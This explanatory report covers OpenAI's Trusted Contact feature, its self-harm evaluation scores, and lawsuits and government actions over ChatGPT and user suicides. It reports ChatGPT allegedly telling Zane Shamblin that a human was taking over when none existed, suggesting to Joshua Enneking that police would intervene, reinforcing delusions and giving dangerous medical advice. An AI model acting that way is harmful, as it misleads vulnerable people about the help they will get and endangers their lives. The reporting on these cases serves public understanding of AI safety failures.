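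OpenAI reported that an update improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 50% in long single conversations. Across several chats, the improvement was 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI didn't give the rates before or after the update. But a share can't exceed 100%, so if the share of safe responses in long single conversations grew by half, it was at most 67% before the update. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, it was at most 50%. Either way, ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of the long-conversation tests more than half a year after OpenAI reported 95% reliability.

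The 95% figure from October could still be accurate, since the May tests were deliberately difficult and focused on cases where the danger only becomes clear over time. But the May results suggest that the October figure covered only part of the problem, and that ChatGPT could refuse open requests for instructions yet miss the danger in a request whose meaning depended on something said much earlier.

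The summaries can be inaccurate. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT more or less cautious than the user's situation requires.

#### Scores from 2026

OpenAI now also tests its models with simulated users who adapt to each reply over an extended conversation. The score is the share of the model's replies that comply with OpenAI's policy. The company published self-harm scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated three days before Trusted Contact launched, and again in August in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026):

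| Model | May 2026 card | August 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 84.2% | |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 97.6% | |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 91.1% |

Newer models aren't reliably safer on this test. In the May card, GPT-5.2 Instant scored better than both of its successors. In August, OpenAI replaced the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 models, and the share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% for the June version to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged a statistically significant regression, but said that trials with real users hadn't shown an increase in undesirable responses and that it would keep monitoring after the launch.

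Trials with real users are a reasonable check, but they are weak at detecting rare events. OpenAI had conceded in the GPT-5.1 document that such measurements have wide error bars, because bad replies in sensitive situations are very uncommon and the trials are relatively small. A real increase in bad replies could easily go unnoticed.

The same models also scored differently in the two columns. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 92.4% in May and 81.6% in August, and GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 swapped ranks. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards because its graders, test data and policies change over time. It also says that the tests are intentionally hard, that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, and that it evaluates the model without the surrounding safeguards. These caveats are fair, but they mean that nobody outside the company can use these numbers to tell how much safer long conversations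 are than they were in August 2025.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated self-harm conversations. Astra also made significant gains in conversations where the user's intent is typically clear only from the conversation as a whole. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their GPT-5.6 counterparts in the simulated conversations, so the improvement a user gets depends on which model answers.

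### Why an alert can help when replies fail

Most of these fixes are meant to improve ChatGPT's next reply. In its May system card, OpenAI reported that about 9% of GPT-5.5 Instant's replies in the hard self-harm simulations broke OpenAI's policy. An alert can help even when the reply is bad, because the friend who receives it can phone or visit. OpenAI therefore had a technical reason to build something like Trusted Contact, apart from the lawsuits. That reason doesn't explain why OpenAI limited the feature to adults who opt in, since teenagers and adults who never open the settings also have long conversations.

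An alert is a useful backup only if the system detects the crises in which ChatGPT's reply fails. Suppose ChatGPT gives a dangerous reply in one crisis out of 100 and the detection system misses one crisis out of five. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen in one crisis out of 500. If they happen in the same conversations, both could happen in as many as one in 100, in which case none of the dangerous replies would be accompanied by an alert.

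How often a classifier misses the same dangers as the model probably depends on why the model's reply failed. A classifier labels text instead of continuing it, so months of affectionate replies shouldn't pull it towards writing another one. An alert could therefore be a good remedy for drift. But if the danger is visible only in last week's messages, a classifier that processes only today's will miss it, just as the model did. The score for Adam's final photograph may be an example of this.

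OpenAI also can't simply make detection as sensitive as possible. In October 2025 it described a trade-off between recall, the share of dangerous conversations its system finds, and precision, the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous. It compared the problem to screening for a rare disease. If 100 in a million conversations are dangerous, a classifier that catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest would flag about 1,090 conversations. About 1,000 of those would be false alarms.

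Sending all of those alerts would needlessly frighten many friends and relatives, and users would soon turn the feature off. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms before a notice goes out, but they can't catch the ten dangerous conversations that the classifier missed.

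## How did one family's lawsuit grow into litigation about many adult users?

The Raines asked for alerts to parents, and only about minors. Ten weeks after they sued, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits over GPT-4o, and six of the seven users were adults. The lawyers' memorandum attached to the San Francisco Superior Court order gives these details:

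| User | Age | Alleged harm | Who sued | County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death by suicide | A parent, Cedric Lacey | San Francisco |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death by suicide | His parents, Kirk and Alicia Shamblin | Los Angeles |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Death by suicide | A parent, Karen Enneking | San Francisco |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Death by suicide | His wife, Kate Fox | Los Angeles |
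| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | Himself | San Francisco |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | Herself | Los Angeles |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions | Himself | Los Angeles |

(The memorandum also gives Enneking's age once as 32, apparently by mistake.)

The three survivors' complaints differ from those of the bereaved families. Tech Justice Law Project listed involuntary commitment, damage to professional reputations and debt among the survivors' harms. The lawyers don't mention suicidal thoughts in Brooks's case, so an alert system that detects only signs of suicide might never have flagged him.

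Parental controls could not have covered most of these people, since only Lacey was young enough. According to Social Media Victims Law Center's *ChatGPT Lawsuits for Suicide & Self Harm (2026)*, he was a high school student in Georgia who first used ChatGPT for homework and turned to it for support as his depression worsened. Ceccanti was a married man of 48. Nobody has the authority over an adult's account that a parent has over a child's, so OpenAI needs either the adult user's agreement to alert someone or a reason to act without it.

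The seven suits make largely the same claims as the Raines' suit. The four families also claim negligence per se, meaning that breaking a law meant to protect people counts as carelessness in itself. They cite California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblins also cite manslaughter. These are civil suits, so nobody faces criminal charges in them. Deliberate encouragement will be hard to prove because the families must connect what ChatGPT wrote to what people at OpenAI intended.

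### Zane Shamblin and the human who never took over

Zane Shamblin started using ChatGPT in October 2023 for his computer science coursework at Texas A&M University. Lanier Law Firm's *Shamblin v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (2026) gives his parents' side of what followed, but it includes a log of his last conversation.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT's manner changed greatly in just over a year. When Zane asked how it was going in November 2023, ChatGPT answered that it was a computer program and had no feelings. In January 2024 he mentioned putting off finding a therapist, and ChatGPT encouraged him to see one. By the end of that year it was writing to him in slang and saving personal details to its memory.

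Zane's mental health declined too. A doctor prescribed antidepressants in December 2024. He finished a master's degree in May 2025 but didn't apply for jobs, which he hid from his family. In July he told ChatGPT that he was spending 16 hours a day on AI apps, from late morning until 3 a.m.

His parents were in regular contact with him, and in 2023 he told them he had once considered suicide in high school. Their lawyers argue that his family, friends and even the people treating him didn't know how dangerous his use of ChatGPT had become. If that's right, he had people who would have responded to an alert. But his first suicidal thoughts came years before he used ChatGPT, which helps OpenAI dispute causation.

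Zane's last conversation with ChatGPT began at 11:36 pm on 24 July 2025 and lasted more than four and a half hours. Within four minutes, he made a remark that could have been a reference to suicide. ChatGPT had just recalled a conversation from over a month earlier in which he had described his despair, and it responded to the remark by offering to keep him company. Missing information from an earlier chat is one likely cause of bad replies, but it doesn't explain this one.

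At 4:08 am, after Zane wrote that he was about to act, ChatGPT replied, "i'm letting a human take over from here", and described this person as trained to support him. It repeated the message four times over the next two minutes, once adding the number of the 988 crisis line. No person joined the chat. Zane kept writing, and at 4:11 ChatGPT returned to its earlier tone and sent him an affectionate farewell.

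The five messages are almost identical, which suggests that ChatGPT had learned a standard reply for emergencies. But when OpenAI described its safeguards a month later, it didn't mention any handover to a human for users at risk of suicide. ChatGPT seems to have promised a nonexistent service to someone who had very little time to look for help elsewhere.

Zane's parents say a reasonable company would have built "hard stops" for conversations about self-harm and suicide. They also argue that safer designs were feasible, and their examples include "robust crisis escalation," according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Escalation could mean a call from trained staff, a transfer to a crisis line or a message to a relative, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on a feature like Trusted Contact.

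The parents' lawyers say OpenAI knew about the dangers of GPT-4o from its moderation systems, its user data and warnings from its safety team. These claims are mostly about risks to users in general, and they don't establish that any employee saw Zane's messages. To show that OpenAI ignored his particular crisis, the lawyers would need that evidence or proof that the company's software had flagged him.

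### Joshua Enneking and the promise of police help

Joshua Enneking's family makes a more direct allegation about alerts. According to *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, from Tech Justice Law (formerly the Tech Justice Law Project), ChatGPT had told Joshua that if he described an imminent suicide plan in detail, the chat would be escalated so that the police could intervene. On the day he died in August 2025, he spent hours giving ChatGPT those details. The family's lawyers call this a cry for help and say that he was waiting for someone to come, but nobody did.

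OpenAI said it had people reviewing threats to others, so the lawyers' claim that there was no human review system is too broad. But OpenAI wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, so if ChatGPT told Joshua what his family alleges, it misdescribed the part of OpenAI's policy he was relying on.

A language model can easily make this kind of mistake, because a sentence about the police stepping in may fit the conversation even if OpenAI has no such arrangement. OpenAI would have to make sure that ChatGPT describes its alerts accurately, including to people who have no contact set up, because better detection alone wouldn't fix this.

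The family's account is a summary by its lawyers, and the full chats could change how the promise should be understood. For example, ChatGPT may have described what usually happens when someone contacts a crisis service, and Joshua may have understood it as a statement about OpenAI. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which also represents the family, says more softly that ChatGPT "suggested" specific, imminent threats would trigger intervention. The difference between a promise and a suggestion matters for a claim that OpenAI misled him.

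### The request for mandatory alerts

Zane Shamblin's parents asked the court for alerts that would cover adults. Their complaint, dated 6 November 2025, requests an order that OpenAI "create mandatory reporting to emergency contacts when users express suicidal ideation" (thoughts of suicide). Courthouse News reported that Stephanie Gray made the same request in her suit over the death of Austin Gray. Her suit had joined the coordination proceedings by late January 2026. Both requests came before OpenAI launched Trusted Contact.

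The Shamblins' lawyers appear to have adapted their list of requests from the Raines' complaint. One passage in the Shamblins' complaint still refers to "vulnerable minor users like Zane", although he was 23. Both families asked for automatic shutoffs for conversations about suicide methods, refusals that users can't get around, warnings about dependency and quarterly audits. The Shamblins dropped the requests for age checks and parental consent, and added a yearly disclosure of internal safety tests. They also changed the Raines' request for reports to the parents of minors into a request for reports to the emergency contacts of all users.

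This is much closer to Trusted Contact than anything the Raines requested, but it differs in important ways:

- It would be mandatory, while Trusted Contact is opt-in.
- A user would only have to express suicidal thoughts, while OpenAI looks for a serious safety concern.
- The request doesn't mention human review before an alert goes out.
- It doesn't explain who would count as an emergency contact, or what should happen when a user hasn't named one.

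The requested order, if applied literally, would produce a huge number of alerts. NPR estimates that more than a million users a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Many of these users would have no contact on file, and some would stop confiding in ChatGPT if they knew it reported them. A judge who granted the request would probably have to narrow it.

The plaintiffs' requests could also conflict in practice. If ChatGPT ended a conversation as soon as a suicide method came up and alerted a contact at the same time, the user might be alone until the contact saw the alert, which could take hours at four in the morning.

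The Shamblins and Gray wanted something stricter than the opt-in system that OpenAI had floated in August 2025, and they didn't get it.

No court has ordered any of these changes. The Shamblins seek such an order partly under the Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. Their lawyers cite the monthly fee Zane paid for ChatGPT Plus as that loss. Relatives of someone who used only the free version would have a harder time meeting this requirement.

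### Why OpenAI wanted one judge and the Raines did not

On 14 November 2025 the lawyers in the seven new suits asked for a coordinated proceeding that would also include the Raines' case. OpenAI filed a brief supporting the request, but the Raines opposed the request. So did First County Bank, which had sued on behalf of a woman whose son killed her after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

Judge Murphy heard arguments on 30 January 2026 and granted the request on 3 February. By then, four suits had joined the original eight: First County Bank's, Gray's, and two by plaintiffs named DeCruise and Jacquez. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 suits. The thirteenth was probably Taylor Rose Knowlton's, which Murphy left out because the court had no confirmation that the lawyers had given proper notice of it.

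Murphy also stayed, or paused, all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over. During the stay, nobody could file a discovery motion or pursue a challenge to a complaint, but the two sides still had to discuss existing disagreements over evidence. OpenAI had requested a stay itself, with a hearing due on 19 February, but the order made that request unnecessary.

The lawyers who wanted coordination estimated in the memorandum that the first eight cases would require testimony from at least 20 OpenAI personnel, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. They said coordination would let them question each OpenAI witness once, share the cost, and prevent two judges from giving opposite answers to the same question. They also wrote that mass settlements almost always depend on some form of consolidation.

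A useful precedent for coordinating the ChatGPT suits was *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), in which a California appeals court approved coordination of about 600 breast implant cases even though they involved different manufacturers and designs. The ChatGPT suits all concern one company and the same model, GPT-4o. The coordination judge can still separate a case with unusual facts.

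OpenAI stood to gain some of the same savings, as well as a pause in the lawsuits. Having a single judge would also make it less likely that one sympathetic case would move ahead of the others and set expectations for them. But a ruling against OpenAI now affects every coordinated suit at once.

The Raines had the most to lose from waiting, though the order doesn't record why they objected. They had sued ten weeks before the others, and OpenAI had already answered their complaint. If their case had stayed separate, their lawyers could have pressed for the first trial and chosen their own strategy, instead of sharing control with other firms, including one that had previously worked on the case.

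First County Bank had a different reason to keep its case separate from the others. The case is about violence against another person, so much of the evidence about self-harm safeguards might not help the bank.

Murphy's stay was to last only until a trial judge took over. Judge Schulman had done so by August 2026, though he can impose a new stay. By December, the number of suits had grown from twelve to 33.

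### The federal murder-suicide case

OpenAI failed to bring all of the litigation under one judge. Emily Lyons, who represents the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, sued in federal court in San Francisco in December 2025. Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Lyons alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that his family was spying on him and encouraged him to kill his mother. First County Bank sued in state court on Adams's behalf.

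In March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because of the related state case. It relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, which allows a federal court to defer to a parallel state case that is likely to settle the same dispute. Chief District Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he criticised OpenAI for "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law".

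Seeborg reasoned that the state court might not resolve everything in the federal case. A design that encourages a user to harm himself may not be the same as one that encourages him to harm someone else. OpenAI might also have known about only one of these risks, which would affect the failure-to-warn claims. Similarly, an alert system built to recognise suicidal users can miss someone who is dangerous to a relative.

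The ruling only allowed the case to continue. Seeborg didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI is to blame for the deaths.

### Lawsuits filed since the launch

More suits were filed around and after the launch of Trusted Contact, but many of them concern earlier events. Paul Hebert sued on 6 May 2026, the day before the launch. He alleges that ChatGPT caused him psychological harm in 2025 and that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications sent that year, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*. If OpenAI received those notifications, his case would involve a failure to act on a warning, which is a different problem from failing to detect a risk.

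Two suits from June 2026 resemble the earlier ones. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Kristie Carrier sues over the death of her daughter, Alice, bringing the same seven causes of action the Raines brought. CBS News reported in *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* that a mother suing OpenAI, apparently Carrier, blames the chatbot's design.

The other plaintiff, Michael Lines, survived a suicide attempt. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o took on the role of God in their conversations. On 28 March 2025 he wrote, "I need you to help me". GPT-4o replied, "I'm not going anywhere", and did not give him a crisis line. Lines's lawyers say GPT-4o was designed to isolate him from friends and family. His messages came more than a year before OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, so his case can't show whether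 the feature works.

Other recent suits concern medical advice and drug use, where an alert about suicide would probably have been no help:

- A college student's family sued on 12 May 2026 over an overdose. They allege that he followed ChatGPT's advice about combining substances, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).
- In July Scott Winters, a former pastor, alleged that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting medical care before he nearly died of a blood clot in the lungs, the Social Media Victims Law Center reported.
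- In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death. They allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

The litigation also still involves minors. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, who would have been too young to use Trusted Contact.

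### What the courts have decided

More than 15 months after the Raines sued, none of the coordinated cases has gone to trial. No settlement or trial date appears to have been announced, and there is no reported ruling on any of OpenAI's main defences.

In December 2026, the parties were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* remains the nearest precedent, and it doesn't bind Schulman.

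The plaintiffs' lawyers expected OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, which limits courts' power to impose liability for speech. In *Garcia*, Judge Anne Conway declined in May 2025 to hold, at that early stage, that another chatbot's output was speech. OpenAI could still make the argument in California with evidence about ChatGPT.

**Does Section 230 protect OpenAI?** OpenAI raised this defence against the Raines, but no judge in the coordinated proceeding has reportedly ruled on it.

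A claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone is less vulnerable to the speech and Section 230 defences, because it concerns how the company responded to a warning rather than what ChatGPT wrote. But American negligence law usually doesn't require one person to protect another unless they have a special relationship, such as a therapist and a patient. OpenAI has already made a related argument in a Florida case about a mass shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

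Joshua Enneking's case may offer a way around that objection. Someone who offers help can become legally responsible if another person relies on the offer and ends up worse off. If ChatGPT told Joshua that the police would come, his family could argue that OpenAI had taken on a duty it wouldn't otherwise have had. They would still have to prove that he relied on the promise, and that he would have sought help elsewhere without it.

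## What did governments and the public demand of OpenAI?

The Shamblins and Stephanie Gray asked courts to order OpenAI to alert adults' emergency contacts, but no judge has done so. Between the Raines' suit in August 2025 and the launch of Trusted Contact in May 2026, government officials also pressured the company by sending warning letters, demanding documents, questioning bereaved parents in public and, in California, passing a law on chatbots and suicide. They focused mostly on children. Several people raised the idea of telling a parent, but no official appears to have ordered OpenAI to notify an adult user's friend or relative.

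### The first month after the Raines sued

On 5 September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI that "the recent deaths are unacceptable", according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They said OpenAI's charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this. State attorneys general supervise charities, so these two had power over OpenAI that most officials lack. They made a broad demand for safe and transparent deployment. Shortly before that letter, 44 attorneys general had written to OpenAI and other companies about chatbots and children.

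The following week the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test for and limit harm to children and teenagers (FTC, 2025). It used its power to compel answers for studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. OpenAI had to reply under oath, but it didn't have to change ChatGPT.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* covered more people than the announcement suggested. It required separate answers about several age groups, including adults aged 18 to 24 and those 25 or over. Companies had to describe the measures they had considered for reducing harm and explain why they had rejected any. For each safety setting that users can change, companies had to state whether it was opt-in or opt-out, whether it differed by age, and how many people had turned it on.

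OpenAI had a modest reason not to quietly drop its August idea of an opt-in emergency contact before answering the FTC, because it would have had to explain why. But the FTC also asked how many people use each setting, which gave companies a reason to avoid opt-in features, since a low number would look bad. The replies were due within 45 days, so OpenAI probably never had to report figures for Trusted Contact.

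### What the parents told the Senate

On 16 September a Senate subcommittee heard from three parents and two experts. Only Matthew Raine's case concerned ChatGPT. Megan Garcia (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*) and a mother who testified as Jane Doe had sued over Character.AI. Senators aimed much of their criticism at Meta.

Two of the parents complained that nobody had warned them. Garcia said Character.AI had no mechanism "to notify an adult" when her 14-year-old son was in danger, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). In his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) said that OpenAI "doesn't call the parents" or the authorities. He also argued that the company knows who these users are, citing Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. But OpenAI could make that estimate without having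 identified any of them.

When senators asked what should change, the witnesses mostly wanted other things:

- Raine wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. He called parental controls "the very, very minimum".
- Garcia wanted age checks that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots.
- Doe wanted safety testing and outside certification before release.
- Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also wanted age checks, and no AI companions for minors.
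- Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association wanted frequent reminders that a chatbot isn't human, and a ban on chatbots calling themselves therapists.

Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Garcia whether parents should have the right to know if a child's conversations show that the child is in danger, and Garcia said yes. Senator Cory Booker later asked Raine in writing how companies should structure a parental notification system. In *Questions for the Record*, Raine (2025) replied that he believed OpenAI's systems had flagged Adam's chats and that the company "certainly did not reach out to us". He argued that ChatGPT shouldn't discuss self-harm with minors at all, and he didn't propose a design for a notification system.

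Adults came up only briefly. Raine said he didn't want "a 20-year-old to be talked to the way my son was". He wanted to change how ChatGPT talks, which would protect adults without notifying anyone about them.

The senators' own proposals were mainly about liability. Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin wanted to make it easier for victims to sue AI companies, and Richard Blumenthal wanted a legal duty of care towards children online. These were only plans for legislation, so they put no new duty on OpenAI. Two days after the hearing, Hawley also demanded documents about chatbot policies from OpenAI and four other companies (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

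OpenAI was clearly paying attention to the hearing. Hawley pointed out that Altman had published an essay on teenagers' safety, freedom and privacy that morning. The hearing plausibly added to the pressure for protections for teenagers, but it is a much weaker explanation for Trusted Contact, which teenagers can't use.

### California's companion-chatbot law

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) on the day the FTC announced its inquiry, according to DLA Piper (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and National Law Review gave its starting date as 1 January 2026. It had been in force for four months when OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, so it is the best candidate for a law that might have required the feature.

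The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) probably covers ChatGPT. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by keeping up a relationship over several interactions. The bill exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Many people use ChatGPT for work, but many also confide in it, and the definition depends on what the system can do. OpenAI could still argue that a general-purpose assistant isn't a companion.

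The main suicide rule protects users of every age. A company may not let its chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The company must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. It must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexual material.

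SB 243 does not mention notifying a parent, friend or other contact, even for minors. The crisis referral goes to the person in crisis. Under the law, the protocol includes this referral but is "not limited to" it, so a company could also alert a contact but doesn't have to. The referral also went to the user in an earlier draft that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed.

The referral rule required something ChatGPT was already supposed to do. The bigger change was that someone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal costs, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. They don't have to report whether anyone got help, so even this requirement gives them little reason to build a system for contacting relatives.

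Other state laws don't appear to require an alert to a contact either. A second California law, AB 489, bans AI developers from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. New York regulated companion chatbots before California did, but DLA Piper described California's SB 243 as the first state law to require specific safety protocols for them. If that's right, New York's law couldn't have required such an alert.

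In December 2025, a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others, demanding better quality control and stronger safeguards for vulnerable people, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). They also wanted companies to "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" who had received harmful sycophantic or delusional replies, as companies do after a data breach, Storyboard18 (2025) reported. Such a notice would tell users that ChatGPT had misled them, but someone deep in a delusion might not believe it, and nobody else would be notified.

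The letter had no legal force of its own. President Trump was planning an executive order to limit states' power to regulate AI, which gave companies some reason to hope they would avoid tougher state rules.

### The separate pressure over violence

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Investigators found that the shooter had made threats on ChatGPT (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). Critics asked why OpenAI hadn't told the police about the account. By April the family of a critically wounded victim was suing OpenAI (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026).

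This criticism was awkward for OpenAI because it already had people reviewing threats to others, and its privacy reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police doesn't apply to such threats. If reviewers had seen the shooter's messages, the dispute would be about their judgement or how serious a threat had to be before they acted, and better detection would not have been enough.

Altman apologised publicly and OpenAI promised safety reforms, but it is much less clear what the company changed in practice. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, four months after the launch of Trusted Contact. The province alleged that OpenAI had flagged the conversations without warning the police and had never delivered the reforms. If the allegations are true, OpenAI's practice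 on police referrals had changed less by then than the company had led people to expect.

Florida's investigation covered both violence and self-harm. Attorney General James Uthmeier announced it on 9 April 2026, saying that OpenAI's activities had "hurt kids, endangered Americans" and helped bring about a mass shooting at Florida State University (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). Prosecutors have charged a man who was then a student with killing two people and injuring six there in April 2025. On 21 April 2026, Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation while the civil one continued.

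Florida prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI for material on its policies and training for users who threaten to harm themselves or others, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* reports that they also wanted a list of everyone working on ChatGPT and organisational charts for three dates, the last of them the day of the FSU shooting. Such records help investigators find out who made a decision, but asking for them doesn't tell a company what safeguard to build.

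Florida's subpoenas came only 16 days before OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, which is very little time to design a feature, recruit and train reviewers, and test the alerts. OpenAI had also raised the idea eight months earlier. The subpoenas could have affected the launch date or how OpenAI presented the feature, but they are very unlikely to have led OpenAI to create it.

Trusted Contact is also a poor answer to the criticism over Tumbler Ridge. It deals with self-harm, and a user planning an attack has no reason to nominate someone who might stop it. People who wanted OpenAI to warn the police were asking it to act without the user's consent, which Trusted Contact requires. But in both the self-harm cases and Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI was accused of telling nobody outside the company about a danger its systems had detected. That accusation probably put more pressure on OpenAI after February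 2026, whether the danger was self-harm or violence.

### Did any rule require Trusted Contact?

The table covers the main government demands before 7 May 2026.

| Source of pressure | What officials wanted | Whom it was meant to protect | Did it require notice to a relative or other contact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and Delaware letter, September 2025 | Safe, transparent deployment | Everyone | No |
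| FTC inquiry, September 2025 | Sworn answers about risks and safeguards | Mainly minors, with questions about adults | No |
| Senate hearing, September 2025 | Evidence for new laws | Mainly minors | No, though a senator asked about parents' right to know |
| SB 243, in force from January 2026 | A suicide protocol with crisis referrals | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | No, the referral goes to the user |
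| Letter from 42 attorneys general, December 2025 | Stronger safeguards and warnings about harmful replies | Everyone | No, the warning goes to the user |
| Florida's investigations, April 2026 | Documents on policies, training and staff | Minors and the wider public | No |

None of these measures required OpenAI to build Trusted Contact. SB 243 was the only new law among them, and OpenAI could comply with it by showing users a crisis line and publishing its protocol. The FTC and Florida could force OpenAI to hand over information, but that power did not let them dictate how ChatGPT must work.

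The feature's design also suggests that the law didn't require it. An opt-in feature would not have satisfied a law requiring OpenAI to notify someone whenever a user was in serious danger. Trusted Contact would fit well with a law requiring companies to offer users the choice, but California's legislature didn't write one.

OpenAI may still have acted partly to avoid stricter rules, as companies often do. By early 2026 it had good reason to expect more laws and investigations. That would explain why it wanted to do something visible about suicide, but it could have done many other things. Officials concerned with all users asked for better replies, crisis referrals and honest warnings, while those who discussed telling a family member meant children's parents. The idea of contacting someone on an adult's behalf appears in OpenAI's August 2025 post and, in a mandatory form, in the Shamblins'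 suit, but it's hard to find in anything a government asked for.

### State lawsuits after the launch

In June 2026, a month after Trusted Contact launched, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. These suits came too late to have caused the feature.

The eight attorneys general each sued in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that people would trust it and use it more. They also say that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They argue that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by misleading the public about safety and not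 adequately disclosing known risks. These claims resemble the families' failure-to-warn claims, but a state can bring them without a bereaved relative as plaintiff.

The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT operates and protect users better. Some also go far beyond the Raines' complaint and want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

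Only eight attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, joined the suit against OpenAI, while 42 took part in litigation against Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The sums at stake could still be large. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

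Xinhua's account of the state suits doesn't mention Trusted Contact, though a short news report could easily leave out a feature that the complaints discuss. In its reply to the eight states, OpenAI cited parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, but not the alert system it had launched for adults five months earlier. That omission is more surprising, because the states accuse OpenAI of deceiving adults as well as harming children. OpenAI may have been answering the accusation that got the most attention, which was about children.

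## How do ChatGPT's alerts to parents and trusted contacts work?

The parental controls that OpenAI cited in its reply to the eight states are older than Trusted Contact. Their alerts work in much the same way, but differ mainly in who has to agree beforehand and which dangers trigger an alert.

### Linking a parent's account to a teenager's

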